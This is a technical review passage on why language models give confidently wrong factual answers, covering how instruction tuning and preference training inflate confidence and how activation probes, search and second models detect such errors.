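An abstention threshold withholds a false claim only if the claim's confidence score is low, and an agreement check catches it only if the claim changes from sample to sample. Suppose a model gives 1898 as Amelia Earhart's birth year with a probability of 0.97 and repeats the date in ten more sampled biographies. The date is wrong, but it passes both checks because it has the high probability and consistency of a fact the model has learned well.

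How much a threshold helps depends on how much more often right answers pass it than wrong ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}$$

In the Mistral-7B counts from Huang and colleagues, 20% of the base model's right answers and 0.9% of its wrong ones passed the 0.95 threshold, so right answers were about 22 times as likely to pass. For the instruction-tuned model, 45% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones passed, so right answers were only about four times as likely to pass.

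An account of confident errors has to explain both why a model produces a wrong answer and why that answer gets a confidence score similar to that of a right one. Most proposed explanations cover only one of these. Nearly all the experiments used questions with short answers, often just a name.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

The simplest explanation for a confident error is that the model never learned the fact. Two related studies looked for confident errors that missing knowledge cannot explain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) searched for them in versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) later added more prompts and a check on the method.

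*HACK* first tests what a model knows. The model answers each question six times, once by picking the most probable token at every step and five times with some random variation. It counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the reference exactly. Llama-3.1-8B passed this test on 66% of TriviaQA's questions and 31% of those in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. On nearly all the other questions, it got none of the six right.

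The researchers then ask the known questions again after a different but harmless introduction. One introduction imitates a child who wants help with a school project, and others ask for accurate answers. When told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about the national animal of Greenland from polar bear to Arctic fox. Across models and introductions in *HACK*, the models got 4–6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions wrong.

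Six matching answers might still be a poor test of knowledge, so *HACK* checks it with steering. It computes the difference between the model's average internal activations for right and wrong answers, then adds that difference to the activations as the model answers again. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already holds the right one. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions, compared with 5–7% on questions where all six answers had been wrong. This supports the distinction, although steering failed to correct about four in five errors on known questions.

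*HACK* and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* both measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, 9–43% of the wrong answers to known questions still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure, compared with 10–40% in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*.

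Answers classed as "certain" here vary widely in first-token probability. In one test of the base version of Mistral-7B, the threshold was only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors on known questions exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of these errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

Such errors are also a small share of all answers. If a model has learned the answers to 66% of the questions, gets 5% of those questions wrong, and gives about a quarter of these wrong answers with high certainty, they make up about 0.8% of all its answers. The 9–43% range excludes confident errors about facts the model never learned.

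Since the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, any threshold will classify some errors as confident, and these might be random. Simhi and colleagues therefore compared the questions that produced confident errors under different introductions. They divided the number of questions that produced such errors under both introductions by the number that did so under either. On Natural Questions, this overlap averaged 13–41%, compared with 4–14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Confident errors therefore recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict. This doesn't prove that they have a special cause, because some questions may attract high-probability answers whatever the introduction.

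Abstention methods based on certainty caught far fewer of these cases than of hallucinations in general, partly because the researchers selected the cases for their high certainty.

### What instruction tuning does to confidence

Huang and colleagues examined the training that follows pretraining by comparing five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including the Mistral-7B pair. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. At the 0.95 threshold, the base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the instruction-tuned models made between 560 and 2,061. Within each pair, the instruction-tuned model made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base model. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

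The exact factors are uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's main comparison shows a 35-fold increase, but another count of the same questions shows a 10-fold increase. The base models make so few confident errors that small differences change the factor greatly. Still, the increase is at least 10-fold in both counts for every pair.

Part of the increase comes from the prompt. Instruction-tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user. Huang and colleagues also gave them the bare question, and counted the confident errors in each case:

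| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the changes to their weights matter. Huang and colleagues conclude that these changes account for most of the increase, but their counts don't support that for every model. Removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The prompts also weren't perfectly matched, because only the base models saw two solved examples.

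To see which stage of training raises confidence, Huang and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers released a copy after every stage. In the table, lower entropy means greater confidence, and the margin is the difference between the logits of the two most probable first tokens.

| Last stage completed | Confident errors | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|
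| Pretraining | 63 | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| Training on sample answers | 258 | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 621 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Training with rewards for verified answers | 852 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Confidence rose at every stage. Answer length cannot explain the rise, because the answers stayed about three tokens long. Right answers became more confident too. The share of questions with a confident right answer rose nearly fourfold, from 6% to 25%, but confident errors increased more than 13-fold.

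### Why repeated sampling often fails

Most of the tuned models' confident errors are stable. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced such an error, 68% of the errors recurred identically. In a test on Mistral-7B, raising the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens) from 0.7 to 1.0 reduced the share of errors that persisted from 68% to 44%, but the right answer appeared in only 12% of cases.

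If a model repeats false answers as consistently as true ones, agreement among its answers is weak evidence of accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, barely better than chance, in instruction-tuned ones.

Other studies of tuned models have found agreement more useful. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.71 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Müller and colleagues found agreement well calibrated on science and mathematics questions. Some of the difference probably comes from which answers were tested. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler agreement score only on answers that had passed the 0.95 threshold, and its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.54. Nearly all such answers are highly repeatable, so the score varies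 little among them. It might rank a full set of answers much better.

Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of instability inside the model. The study used 532 factual yes-or-no questions in 11 subjects. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer all of them, it got 36% wrong, and on 58% of those errors it stated a confidence of at least 80%.

Okutomi then ran some of the questions through three small open models, adding slight random noise to the numerical form of the input. If confident errors were fragile, the noise should have shifted the models' internal activations more on questions with confident wrong answers than on questions with confident right answers. The average shift was nearly the same in both groups, differing by at most 0.13 standard deviations.

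This is weak evidence that confident errors are stable. Each group had only 40 questions per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B the uncertainty interval includes a difference of about half a standard deviation. A test with reworded questions used only 12 questions per group. The labels also came from GPT-4.1 mini's answers, so the open models may have answered some of the "wrong" questions correctly. The resampling results are stronger evidence because they concern each model's own errors.

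### What a stricter threshold can still catch

Raising the threshold helps a little. Huang and colleagues took the answers that had passed the 0.95 threshold from two tuned models and withheld the least certain fifth. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

These gains of 3.1 and 5.5 percentage points look small partly because most of the answers were already right. For Mistral-7B, the figures imply that the stricter policy withheld about 420 of roughly 1,400 confident errors (30%), along with 690 right answers (17%). For Qwen3-8B, it withheld 37% of the errors and 14% of the right answers. Above 0.95, the confidence score still helps somewhat to distinguish right answers from errors, but removing most of the remaining errors would also remove many right answers.

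Huang and colleagues also tested methods that change the prompt, compare samples or adjust how the model picks tokens. When required to keep at least 97% of the confident right answers, these methods removed at most about 8% of the confident errors. The rate was low partly because the requirement was strict. An entropy-based check removed 42% of Mistral-7B's confident errors when they let it discard 16.5% of the right answers.

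The effect of a prompt also varied between models. Telling Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" when uncertain removed 75% of its confident errors but kept only 65% of its right answers. The same instruction removed 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors and kept 99% of its right answers.

### How the wrong answer gains its lead

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B. Each layer adjusts the internal activations, and the model converts the last layer's activations into logits. Huang and colleagues applied the same conversion to earlier layers, using a technique called the logit lens, to see which token would have the highest logit at each layer.

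For confident answers from Mistral-7B, the margin between the top two tokens stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26. It then rose above 4 within three layers. If only two tokens had any chance, a margin $M$ would give the leading one a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-M}}$$

which is 57% for a margin of 0.3 and 98% for a margin of 4.

The margin did not predict errors in advance, because it changed in almost the same way for right and wrong answers. Other information in the activations partly separated right answers from wrong ones, and probes use that information.

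The late rise does not explain why instruction tuning produces more confident errors. The researchers selected answers that ended with high confidence, so the margin had to become large at some point. The base model's few confident errors showed the same late rise. The Llama-3.1-8B comparison is better evidence that tuning widens the margin, because it covers all the questions at each stage.

#### Why preference training widens the margin

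Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The loss that training tries to reduce is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. This loss falls as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training always pushes for a wider gap. If the model has not learned the facts that make one answer better, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident in the preferred answer.

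The mathematics gives the direction of this push but not how much it matters in practice. The strength of the push is $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which has fallen to less than 4% of its initial value by the time $\beta\Delta$ reaches 4. DPO also cannot be the only cause, since confident errors had already quadrupled in Llama-3.1-8B before preference training began.

#### Capping the margin

The proposed remedy replaces $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a cap:

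$$M_{\max} = 3.8 \times \exp\left(-\frac{H}{\ln N}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the first token before preference training, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 when the model starts out certain of the first token and falls towards 1.4 as its first-token probabilities approach uniform. A pair of answers stops influencing the training once it reaches its cap.

Huang and colleagues further trained the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs, with and without the cap. After one pass through the data, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, it reduced them by 35%, from 2,409 to 1,559, and accuracy was 47.6% with the cap and 43.8% without it.

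Most of that 35% comes from avoiding new errors during training. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this extra training, so the capped version improved on its starting point by only 3.5% and still made far more confident errors than the base model. In single-pass tests on four starting models, the reductions ranged from 2% to 11%, and the method made little difference to Qwen3-8B. In a test on 2,000 questions, a simpler version with the same cap for every pair left 142 confident errors, compared with 138 for the adjustable cap and 153 for ordinary DPO.

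### Why the model has a wrong answer to give

A wider margin makes an answer more confident, but it does not explain why the leading answer is false. For confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the model's candidates. On PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, its median rank was 16 for Qwen3-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B. This suggests that the models often know something about the better-known facts but little or nothing about the obscure ones.

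#### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues explain errors about obscure facts by comparing two tasks: generating true statements and recognizing them. Imagine a test set that is half true statements from the training distribution and half random plausible errors. A base model can serve as a classifier if we call a statement true whenever the model's probability for it exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. If this classifier is wrong on a share $m$ of the test set, the share of errors in the text that the model generates satisfies

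$$\text{err} \ge 2m - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of true statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and their share of the training distribution.

Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.003. If $m$ is 0.10 and $\delta$ is 0.02, at least 17.7% of the birthday statements the model generates will be false.

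The rule described earlier for birthdays that appear only once in the training data is a special case. Kalai and colleagues prove it using the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. If 20% of the examples in a sample occur exactly once, the next example from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being new. A calibrated model must leave about that much probability for birthdays it has not seen. Since no pattern predicts the right dates, nearly all of this probability goes to wrong ones.

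The bound assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that plausible errors far outnumber true statements, and that $\delta$ is small. It also assumes error-free training text, which makes the bound conservative, since errors in real text would probably lead to more hallucinations.

The bound explains why errors occur, but not why models are confident in them. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 0.3%, so an abstention policy could easily catch its guess. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, an agreement check would have caught the error. The base models in Huang and colleagues' experiments likewise made many errors but very few confident ones.

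#### Associations that lead to the wrong answer

Tong and colleagues study errors in which a model follows a strong but misleading association. In one example, a model has to identify a musician as either Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. According to the prompt, the musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. Both men recorded for the label, but only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, possibly because its training text linked him more strongly with the label.

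In their formal account, each answer depends on an association, or "key". If each key reliably leads to its own answer, the odds of the right answer are proportional to

$$\frac{P(k_r)}{P(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

where $k_r$ and $k_w$ are the right and wrong keys and $x$ is the question. The first ratio compares how common the two associations are in the training text, and the second compares how strongly the question is tied to each. Suppose the wrong association is three times as common and the question is twice as strongly tied to it. If nothing else favours either key, the odds are 6 to 1 against the right answer, so the wrong one gets a probability of 86%.

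Tong and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by training three models further on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The more often one association appeared in this training, the more the model later preferred the matching answer. The score measuring this preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 for one model but only from 0.00 to 0.06 for another.

They also blanked out individual keywords in questions that asked a model to choose between two scientists. Single keywords strongly influenced both right and wrong answers, but keywords pulled in opposite directions more often in questions the model got wrong (19% of keyword pairs) than in those it got right (14%).

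This account can explain both the error and the model's confidence in it, since a dominant wrong association makes the answer false and raises its probability. It might also explain why a harmless introduction can make a model miss a question it normally gets right, although Tong and colleagues did not test that. Most of their evidence comes from choices between two candidates, while an open question has many more possible answers.

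Tong and colleagues also sorted errors by their apparent cause, using repeated answers and a separate test of what the model knew. On TriviaQA, they attributed 48% of errors to wrong knowledge, 37% to missing knowledge and 11% to distracting context. Only 2% came from unstable reasoning, the kind of error that repeated sampling catches best. The categories overlap, and the sorting rules differed between datasets, so these shares are rough.

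#### Answering when abstention would be better

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions they should decline. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each reply, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", with the highest logit among all other tokens. The higher of the two matched the model's choice to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

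This difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, which shows that the models had some information about whether a question could be answered. But the difference still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then searched each network for the components that influence whether it answers or abstains. They found a small group, typically about 5% of the components they examined. The components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, and the later ones often could not offset the effect of the earlier ones.

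Strengthening the abstaining components reduced unwarranted answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to about 42%. In another test, removing the components that favour answering switched 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way, even though it should have made the models abstain more.

The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, the main concern of selective abstention. It helps explain why a model answers at all, but not why the model produces a particular false answer or gives that answer a high probability.

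Grading that rewards guessing, discussed earlier, also explains why a model answers instead of abstaining. If developers use such grades in training, they could raise the model's confidence too. Suppose three possible answers have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. A model earns the highest average score by always giving the first one, so training pushes its probability of giving that answer towards 100%, although the answer is still right only 40% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors rose after training with rewards for verified answers, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

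### Confident errors in longer text

None of these experiments counted confident errors in biographies or other long-form output, and the rates they found may not apply there. PopQA and TriviaQA require an answer about every subject, including obscure ones, but a model writing a biography can leave out facts it has not learned well.

The 0.95 measure also works poorly on longer answers. Huang and colleagues tested a tuned version of Mistral-7B that answered in sentences of about 10 to 12 tokens instead of just a name. By this measure, it made 13 confident errors and its base model made 186. Ordinary choices of wording can pull a sentence's geometric mean below 0.95, so the lower count did not mean that the tuned version was more cautious. At a threshold of 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341.

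A score for a whole sentence in a biography can therefore miss a confident error because other words in the sentence were hard to predict. Scoring only the tokens that carry each claim reduces this problem and the opposite one described earlier, in which easily predicted words hide an uncertain date.

Stable false associations probably carry over from short answers to long-form text, since a model draws on the same training for both. If it gives the same wrong birth year in ten short answers, it is likely to repeat the mistake in ten biographies.

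Long text can also create confident errors in a way that a one-word answer cannot, because early mistakes can cause later ones, as the SALT experiments on DNA translation showed. A mistake that follows logically from an earlier one can have a very high probability. Suppose a model is unsure of Earhart's birth year and writes 1898 with a probability of 0.4. Later in the same biography, it says she was 38 when she disappeared in July 1937. She was 39, but 38 is consistent with the wrong birth year, so the model might give it a probability of 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 would withhold the birth year but release the false age.

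An agreement check could catch this error if each sample were a completely new biography, because the stated age would change with the birth year. Sampling only new endings for the same draft would not help, since every ending would follow from the same wrong date.

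## Detecting errors from internal activations and outside evidence

Even when a confident error looks just like a known fact in a model's output, the model's internal activations may differ between facts it learned and facts it made up, and search results or a second model may contradict the error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models learn to say "I don't know", the errors that remain are mostly confident ones, which makes this evidence more important.

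### How a probe works

At every token, each layer of a model produces an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activation vector at token $i$ in one chosen layer, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The score is 0.88 when the expression in brackets equals 2 and 0.12 when it equals −2. A high score means a probable error, so $1 - p_i$ can serve as a confidence score. A researcher fits $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to text with labelled errors, adjusting them until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

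The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation and can flag a doubtful name as soon as the model writes it. Most of the work is labelling the text used to train the probe. The operator also needs access to the activations, which rules out most commercial models.

### Training probes on long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect false entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity is a run of the model's own tokens, like the rule-based pieces in MUCH, so the researchers could attach its label directly to those tokens' activations.

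To get enough errors, the researchers used LongFact and about ten times as many new prompts on specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels both counted as hallucinations, so a true detail that the search could not confirm was counted as an error.

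The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a second test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities.

That false-flag rate is high enough to affect the measured AUROC. Suppose a fifth of the entities are false and the system labels all of those correctly, but also flags 16% of the true ones at random. A perfect detector would then have a measured AUROC of only about 0.81. The probes scored higher, so either the labels are more accurate on real answers, false entities are more common, or the probes have learned some of the labelling system's biases. For example, both might tend to flag obscure details.

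The probe reads activations from a layer 95% of the way through the network. For the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the training set was about 25,000 mostly long answers from five models. In a false phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Training therefore began by treating every token in a false entity as false, then gradually shifted to requiring only one high score in each false entity and low scores throughout each true one. An entity's final score is its highest token score.

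A second version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small additions to the model's weights that make errors easier to detect. The adapters can also change what the model writes. Without a penalty for departing from the original model's output, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 71% to 63%. Adding the penalty prevented this loss and left the AUROC on LongFact at 0.89.

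### Results on long and short answers

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is the share of errors that the linear probe catches at a threshold where it also flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Best token-based score | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% |
| HealthBench (long, medical) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% |
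| TriviaQA (short) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% |

The linear probe's lead is largest on long answers, and it does not always lead on short ones. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, plain token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. All the TriviaQA scores are also inflated, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

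The 0.71 figure for semantic entropy comes from an adapted version of the method. For each entity, the researchers sampled ten continuations of the text just before it and measured how much they differed in meaning. Continuations can differ because several true facts could complete the sentence, or agree because they all follow from an earlier mistake in the draft. Asking a separate question about each entity might have given a stronger baseline, so the gap of 0.16 may overstate the probe's advantage over sampling methods in general.

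Asking the model in a follow-up message whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked fairly well on short answers (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on long ones (0.58 to 0.68).

Linear probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of short-trained probes on TriviaQA. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind long-trained probes on LongFact, and more short examples did not close the gap. Someone who wants to monitor long answers therefore can't avoid the expensive labelling by training on quiz questions.

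Probes also worked on text by other models. The monitoring model reads the finished text, and its probe scores the resulting activations. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did better on text by smaller models. One likely reason is that a small model does not recognize some of the true but obscure facts that a large model writes.

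#### An abstention test

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention only on SimpleQA's short questions. The system stopped the model and replied "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for a token passed 0.5. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B answered 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With it, the model answered 19% and got 50% of those right. These figures imply that the probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too great for practical use.

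### Whether probes catch confident errors

The study of entities does not report results for confident errors separately. The most direct evidence comes from *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), which tested probes on short numerical answers calculated from company filings. The model worked through each problem step by step, and an answer counted as confident if eight new samples all agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two question sets, 15–23% of confident answers were wrong. The table gives AUROCs on FinQA.

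| Model | Best output score, confident answers | Probe, confident answers | Probe before the answer, confident answers | Probe, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The output scores, token probabilities and P(True), were only slightly better than chance among confident answers, while the probe lost little of its accuracy. Access to labels does not explain the difference, since a classifier trained on the same labels to combine the output scores reached only 0.54 to 0.65. The probe also did better on the other question set, TAT-QA, but that set had too few confident errors to confirm the advantage.

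Two of Wang's controls make the result less impressive. A probe on a network with random weights had an AUROC of 0.63 on a sample of all answers, so surface features of the text account for part of the signal. A probe that read the activations before the model began its answer did nearly as well as the full probe, so much of the signal concerns the question rather than the particular answer. In a biography, such a signal might show that the subject is obscure without showing which claims are false.

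If a reviewer checked the 20% of all answers that the probe rated most doubtful, they would find 26–40% of the confident errors, depending on the model. If they used P(True) to choose the answers instead, they would find 7–23%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, made a similar comparison on fixed claims that models judged true or false. For each of 15 open models, they used the half of the claims that the model answered "yes" or "no" most confidently. On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, the median gain in AUROC from using a probe instead of the model's own confidence was 0.18 or 0.30, depending on the type of probe. On three other datasets, the median gain was at most 0.12. The gain also varied between models, never exceeding 0.06 for Llama-405B but reaching 0.42 for Qwen3-27B.

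A probe can detect an error even when the model's activations show no sign of the right answer. Huang and colleagues trained probes to recover the correct name from activations during confident errors and found that the activations generally did not contain it. The activations may show that a name is unfamiliar, which is enough for the model to abstain but not to correct the error.

#### Why 0.87 and 0.70 are not comparable

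Among short answers that had passed the 0.95 threshold, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.73 for the entropy of the final layer's token probabilities. This looks much weaker than the entity probe's 0.87, but the tests differ in three ways:

- The probe learned from thousands of labelled answers, while entropy needs no training.
- The probe scored entities inside long text, while entropy scored short answers.
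- The probe faced all kinds of errors, while entropy faced only confident ones.

The last difference alone could account for the gap. Suppose half of a model's errors are hesitant and half are confident. A detector that ranks every hesitant error below every correct item, but ranks confident errors below correct items in only 74% of pairs, has an overall AUROC of 0.87, even though it does no better than the entropy score on confident errors.

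Labels do not always help. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six small models to abstain on short questions. One version learned to decline questions it had answered wrongly, and the other learned to decline questions on which its token probabilities were low. At similar coverage, the two versions had no detectable difference in error rates. Token probability, which requires no labels, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86 over all answers, yet 36% of all items were wrong answers given with too much confidence to be flagged. Labels could have taught the first version to decline such questions, but any benefit was too small to detect in a test of 700 questions.

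A fair experiment would compare both signals on the same claims. Researchers could have people label the claims in a large set of biographies, then keep only the claims that recur in ten new samples and whose key tokens have a probability above 0.95. They would score these claims with final-layer entropy, a probe, and a classifier trained on the output scores using the same labels as the probe. Testing on subjects absent from the training data, and measuring AUROC both within and across biographies, would show whether the probe detects individual false claims or only difficult subjects. None of the studies described here ran this test.

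### Changes of topic, task and format

A probe can fail when the text differs from its training data. In Wang's study, probes trained on one set of financial questions lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when tested on the other set, where they typically did worse than the model's own output scores. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and about 0.65 on new ones.

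One reason may be that errors on different tasks produce different activation patterns. For each of several datasets, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) computed the direction from the average activations of correct answers to those of hallucinations. The directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.15, and probes transferred better between datasets with more similar directions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) compared six areas of knowledge in five models and found that hallucinations in each area involved different neurons.

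Other results are more encouraging. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA and on questions asked in dialogue. These probes scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on the target questions, but 20 to 30 points above methods based on token probabilities. The entity probe did no worse on HealthBench, whose prompts it had never seen, but the topic was not new because its training prompts included medicine.

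*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested probes on models that operate websites by choosing from a list of possible actions. Just presenting the list in a different format made the probes much less accurate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes built for Google's Gemini models also struggled with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

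Follow-up work on longer text has had mixed results. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes made from small neural networks outperformed linear ones on LongFact. But in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), where models answered from a supplied document, probes scored individual tokens with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.64, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for a detector that did not use the activations. Detectors in that task look for statements that the document does not support. Such statements can still be true, so knowing whether a model recognizes a fact is less useful.

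### Searching for evidence

Search can expose an error no matter how often the model repeats it. If every sampled biography gives Amelia Earhart's birth year as 1898, an encyclopedia page that gives 1897 still contradicts them. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) recommends adding retrieval for this reason.

The result is only as reliable as the sources. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) identifies this weakness in retrieval-based detectors generally. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, adds that search results can be out of date and that several pages may all derive from one article. If they do, five matching pages are no better evidence than one. Also, if an early search identifies the wrong person, later searches can produce a consistent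 account of that person.

Misleading pages can create confident errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, rewrote supporting passages to include plausible falsehoods and gave them to three models along with short questions. On some questions that the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage, they gave mostly wrong answers with one, and their uncertainty stayed low. A detector that feeds search results back to the original model therefore needs a way to check that the source is reliable, as well as that the answer matches it.

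The cost of checking each claim also makes it impractical to search for every one while the model is still writing.

### Asking a second model

A second model can judge a claim without a search, but it helps only if it does not share the first model's mistake. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the share of false claims that both accept as

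$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4%, so the second model catches 80% of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and the second model catches only 51%.

Choosing a second model from another developer helps only slightly, if at all. With one type of probe as the judge, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the example, that drop in correlation would raise the share of errors caught from 51% to 59%. The measured benefit was smaller. Using a model from a different family lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with this probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another type. The second model's accuracy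 mattered at least as much as its family.

When the models answered "yes" or "no" themselves, their agreement was more reliable on some tasks than on others. Of the claims that both accepted, fewer than 3% were false in a set of simple facts and comparisons, but 8–37% were false in three sets of claims about supplied texts. All these tests used fixed claims, but errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

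Some shared errors are detectable without labels. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. This will usually happen when a false belief is firmly held.

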